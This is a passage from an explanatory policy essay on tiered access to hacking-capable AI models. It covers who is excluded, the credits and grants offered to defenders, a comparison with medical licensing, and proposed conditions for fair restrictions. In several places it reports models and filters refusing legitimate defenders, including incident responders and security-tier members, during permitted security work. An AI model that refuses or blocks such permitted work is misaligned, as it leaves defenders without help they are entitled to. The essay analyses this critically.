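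Hugging Face advised choosing a capable model that can run on one's own machines and testing it before an emergency. It did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards. The advice suits a company with spare computers. Under the announcement, one reader asked whether smaller firms were simply "flapping in the breeze", and another answered that four of NVIDIA's desktop AI machines would be enough. A regional hospital with two security staff could afford four such machines, but the staff would also have to learn to run the model and keep it working for an emergency that may never come.

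Anthropic has since partly addressed this problem. Its Defense tier, open since October, covers responding to a break-in, so a company that applied beforehand should be blocked far less often. OpenAI's Blue tier covers similar work on some of its models. A victim that hadn't heard of the programs before the attack would still be in Hugging Face's position.

Defenders in other countries may have no program to apply to. Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that restrictions by the US government and American companies push other countries to build their own models or rely on open ones. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and British companies including BAE Systems have announced a "fully sovereign" model. OpenAI plans to extend its program over time to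 "trusted democratic allies", which would still exclude hospitals in many countries.

When an American company turns these defenders away, they instead use a model that has no vetting or monitoring, and the American developers can no longer see how they use AI. Exclusion therefore harms the people excluded and undermines the developers' own safety aims.

Rejected applicants usually complain that they weren't given an explanation. Hurel has little objection to tiers themselves and lists good reasons for them, such as vetting experts and controlling the setting in which they work. The difficulty is accountability, which includes who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public, and what people who are denied access can do about it. Applicants rejected by OpenAI often have little recourse, while those rejected by Anthropic can reapply after a week.

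### Limits that loosen

OpenAI and Anthropic reply that the limits are temporary, and they have loosened many of them. Anthropic now takes applications for models that it first offered only by invitation, and it has narrowed the hacking and biology filters that apply to the public. Most of what ordinary people need to protect themselves was never restricted. According to OpenAI, people ask ChatGPT more than 15 million times a month whether something is a scam.

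But each new model tends to start with strict limits again. OpenAI's newest general models refuse Blue members about as often as everyone else, and in April the company predicted that later models would need "more expansive defenses". So a freelancer in the lower tier keeps getting better tools, but some months after the large firms.

How much a delay in legitimate access matters depends on how soon attackers can get a comparable open-weight model. Once they can, restrictions mainly burden the people who obey them. Suppose a strong model comes out in January and attackers can download something similar in July. Freelancers who get legitimate access in March have four months to use it before attackers catch up. If they have to wait until September, the restriction puts them two months behind the attackers, and they would have done better to ignore the program and download the open model in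 July.

### Credits and funds for defenders

The companies also offer free or cheaper access to defenders who couldn't otherwise afford it. This aid can give defenders a fairer chance to qualify, and it can spread the benefits if the recipients protect other people.

| Aid, 2026 | Value | What recipients get | Who should benefit | Recipients named at the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation grants, March | $12.5 million | Grants | Open-source projects | Two of the foundation's own security programs, which manage the money |
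| OpenAI grants, April | $10 million | Credits for its models | Teams that fix open-source software and critical infrastructure | Socket, Semgrep, Calif, Trail of Bits |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million | Credits for its models | Organizations that help open-source maintainers | None |
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | $1 billion | Cheaper access, training, technical help | Water, power, local government, small banks, nonprofits, maintainers | One partner, for a pilot |

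#### OpenAI's billion dollars

OpenAI's largest offer is aimed at the right organizations. Water systems, power companies and local governments have long lacked the money, staff and time for security, as Axios noted in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). OpenAI intends recipients to use the $1 billion within six months, by early March 2027. It planned to start in the United States and include partner countries within weeks.

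The commitment consists of "credits, access and training rather than cash", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. OpenAI presumably values the credits at the price it charges customers, so they cost the company less than their stated value. It announced the program on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, the model it had delayed because of its hacking ability, and probably welcomed the good publicity.

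Using the money in time may be difficult. If OpenAI divided it equally among the 2,000 organizations it had already approved, each would get $500,000 to spend in half a year. A bank could manage that, but a water company with one IT administrator would have trouble spending a tenth of it, because somebody has to read the model's findings and decide what to repair. The money is more likely to reach small utilities through intermediaries. OpenAI recognized this in its April plan, which intended to use security vendors and others to reach small hospitals, school districts and water companies, because these organizations lack the capacity to run such models themselves.

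OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes one intermediary, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which helps thousands of American public bodies, including public hospitals and schools, with security. OpenAI is training a first group of the center's members, who get hands-on help with checking and repairing flaws. OpenAI also held a separate meeting for utilities that come from 40 states and serve more than half of the US population. The meeting suggests that OpenAI is at least talking to the people it means to help, though that is far from repairing a water system.

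The best sign that such aid can work comes from a smaller offer. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. OpenAI reports that they found and fixed weaknesses while the water kept running, but it doesn't say how many utilities there were or how many accepted the offer. By early December, half of the six months had passed. The most useful figure OpenAI could publish is the share of the $1 billion that small organizations had used, counted separately from the security vendors that serve them.

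#### Aid for open-source maintainers

The Next Web (2026) argued that Anthropic's $35 million pointed "at the real bottleneck" because it would pay for patching, which had fallen behind the search for flaws. The fund will support organizations that patch flaws in widely used projects, automate parts of that work, or redesign software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Anthropic is starting with a few large grants to learn what works and says it will name the first recipients later.

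The fund pays in credits, though, and maintainers are mostly short of time. Divided among the 680 projects to which Anthropic had reported flaws by November, $35 million comes to about $51,000 each. A volunteer could hire help for several months with that much cash, but Claude credits give them more draft patches to check, and the 1Password experiment suggests that checking patches for difficult flaws takes a skilled engineer. Anthropic has also given money directly, but only $4 million through Glasswing. The grants that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March, from seven donors including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, look more useful to maintainers per dollar.

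Individual maintainers can also get a free Claude subscription. Willison (2026), in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*, reports that the February offer was six months of a $200-a-month plan for up to 10,000 people, worth $1,200 per person and up to $12 million in total at full price. A maintainer's project needed 5,000 stars, which are users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a million downloads a month from a popular library of JavaScript code. These thresholds can miss important projects, since a small component can go unnoticed inside thousands of programs, so Anthropic also invited people who maintain "something the ecosystem quietly depends on" to apply.

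The benefit still lasts only six months under Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*. It lowers the price of a subscription but doesn't loosen the filters, so a maintainer who needs to test an exploit still has to qualify for a security tier.

The aid has reached established security firms and open-source organizations, which can apply for grants and know how to use them. Small utilities have probably received some, mostly through intermediaries. Defenders outside the United States had little more than a plan to include them.

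### Licenses and prescriptions

Societies already restrict access to some things whose benefits they promise to everyone. Most people accept that they can't buy strong antibiotics without a prescription or practice surgery without a license, and they don't conclude that medicine is only for doctors. Patients benefit without holding a license, and if one doctor refuses to help, they can see another.

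In the United States, drug companies mostly don't write these rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine needs a prescription, state medical boards decide who may practice, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers the doctors who may prescribe drugs that people often abuse, such as opioids. Drug companies make money from prescriptions but can't choose which doctors write them.

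Doctors can also challenge a refusal. A medical board that wants to take away a license has to tell the doctor why and hold a hearing, and the doctor can then go to court. The DEA has to give its reasons and offer a hearing before it turns down a registration. If it sees an immediate danger, it can suspend a registration first and hold the hearing afterward. The same procedure would suit an AI developer that suspects an account has been stolen.

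The FDA sometimes removes a restriction when the evidence supports it. In 2023 it approved nonprescription sales of a naloxone nasal spray, which reverses opioid overdoses, after the maker showed that ordinary people could use it correctly. This is close to Altman's idea of relaxing constraints with more evidence, except that the maker had to convince an outside regulator.

Licensing can also give some people the power to decide who competes. Practicing dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which told people who weren't dentists to stop selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board like that can break antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. Anthropic and OpenAI combine more roles than the dentists did, because they write the criteria, judge the applicants, sell the product and hear whatever appeals they allow.

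The comparison also fits the government's role in AI poorly. Semafor, writing about the White House's unpublished review of AI models, pointed out that regulators don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety. Its columnist suspected that officials had little to hide yet because they were still working out how to judge the models.

The main reason not to copy medical licensing directly is that AI models are replaced so quickly. A dispute over a medical license can take years, but the doctor's skills will still be valuable when it ends. Several newer models would have replaced Mythos 5 by the end of a one-year dispute over access to it. Formal standards face the same objection, and Hurel suggests phasing them in, with basic disclosure rules now and the full standards later.

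### Conditions for keeping the promise

A developer that restricts a capability can't keep the promise of equal capabilities for everyone, but it can still keep the other promises if the restriction meets certain conditions. Five conditions seem to matter most. Medicine meets most of them, while OpenAI and Anthropic meet some.

The developer should show that the restriction is needed, with evidence that the capability would give attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic did this fairly well for exploits when it published its Firefox test, in which Mythos 5 far outdid the older model available to the public. OpenAI never gave similar evidence for streaming o3's answers, which it put behind an ID check. The comparison has to be with the best model an attacker could download, so evidence from before GLM-5.3's release is now out of date.

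Applicants should be able to read the criteria for access. Anthropic's list for its Red Team tier mostly meets this standard, but OpenAI's factors fall short of the "clear, objective criteria" it promised in April. The US government does worst because its review is secret, which leaves small AI companies and outside researchers guessing, as Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) reports. Medical boards publish their criteria even though this helps impostors, and rely on checking documents. An AI developer could do the same and keep secret only the signs it uses to spot fraud.

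Someone who fails an access check should be told why and be able to appeal. The explanation could name only a category, such as identity, employer, country or planned work, which would tell an attacker little. The appeal should go to a person who can change the result, which OpenAI's support staff cannot do.

The cost of hearing appeals looks small. In the earlier hypothetical example, the check refused 585 of 10,000 applicants. If all of them appealed and each case took half an hour, one employee would need a little over seven weeks. Making the review independent is harder. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models, and wants other companies to do something similar. Directors still answer for the company's success, so an outside body that examined a sample of refusals each quarter would be a stronger check, and closer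 to what Altman promised about decisions.

The restriction should also end on a set date unless the developer renews it with new evidence. Six months would be reasonable for hacking, given how quickly open-weight models have caught up, and biology might justify longer. OpenAI lifted its temporary limit on GPT-5.6, but the published rules for both companies' security tiers contain no end date. Early access for governments also needs a time limit. Hurel wonders whether the 30 days in the June order are the minimum a security review requires or "simply the period that proved negotiable".

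Finally, the developer should collect as little information as it can, though this can make misuse harder to trace. Zuckerberg offers everyone a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a person does, but he also wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems. Meta couldn't do both if the private agent were good at hacking. In April, OpenAI put visibility ahead of privacy, warning that its more permissive models might come with limits on uses it can't see.

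A reasonable compromise is to require more of users only as the danger grows. Proof of a single fact about the user, without a name, could be enough for malware analysis. A contractor who needs a model that writes exploits might show a passport once and have the images deleted right after the check. The contractor might also keep 30 days of records on their own servers, where software would look for signs of misuse.
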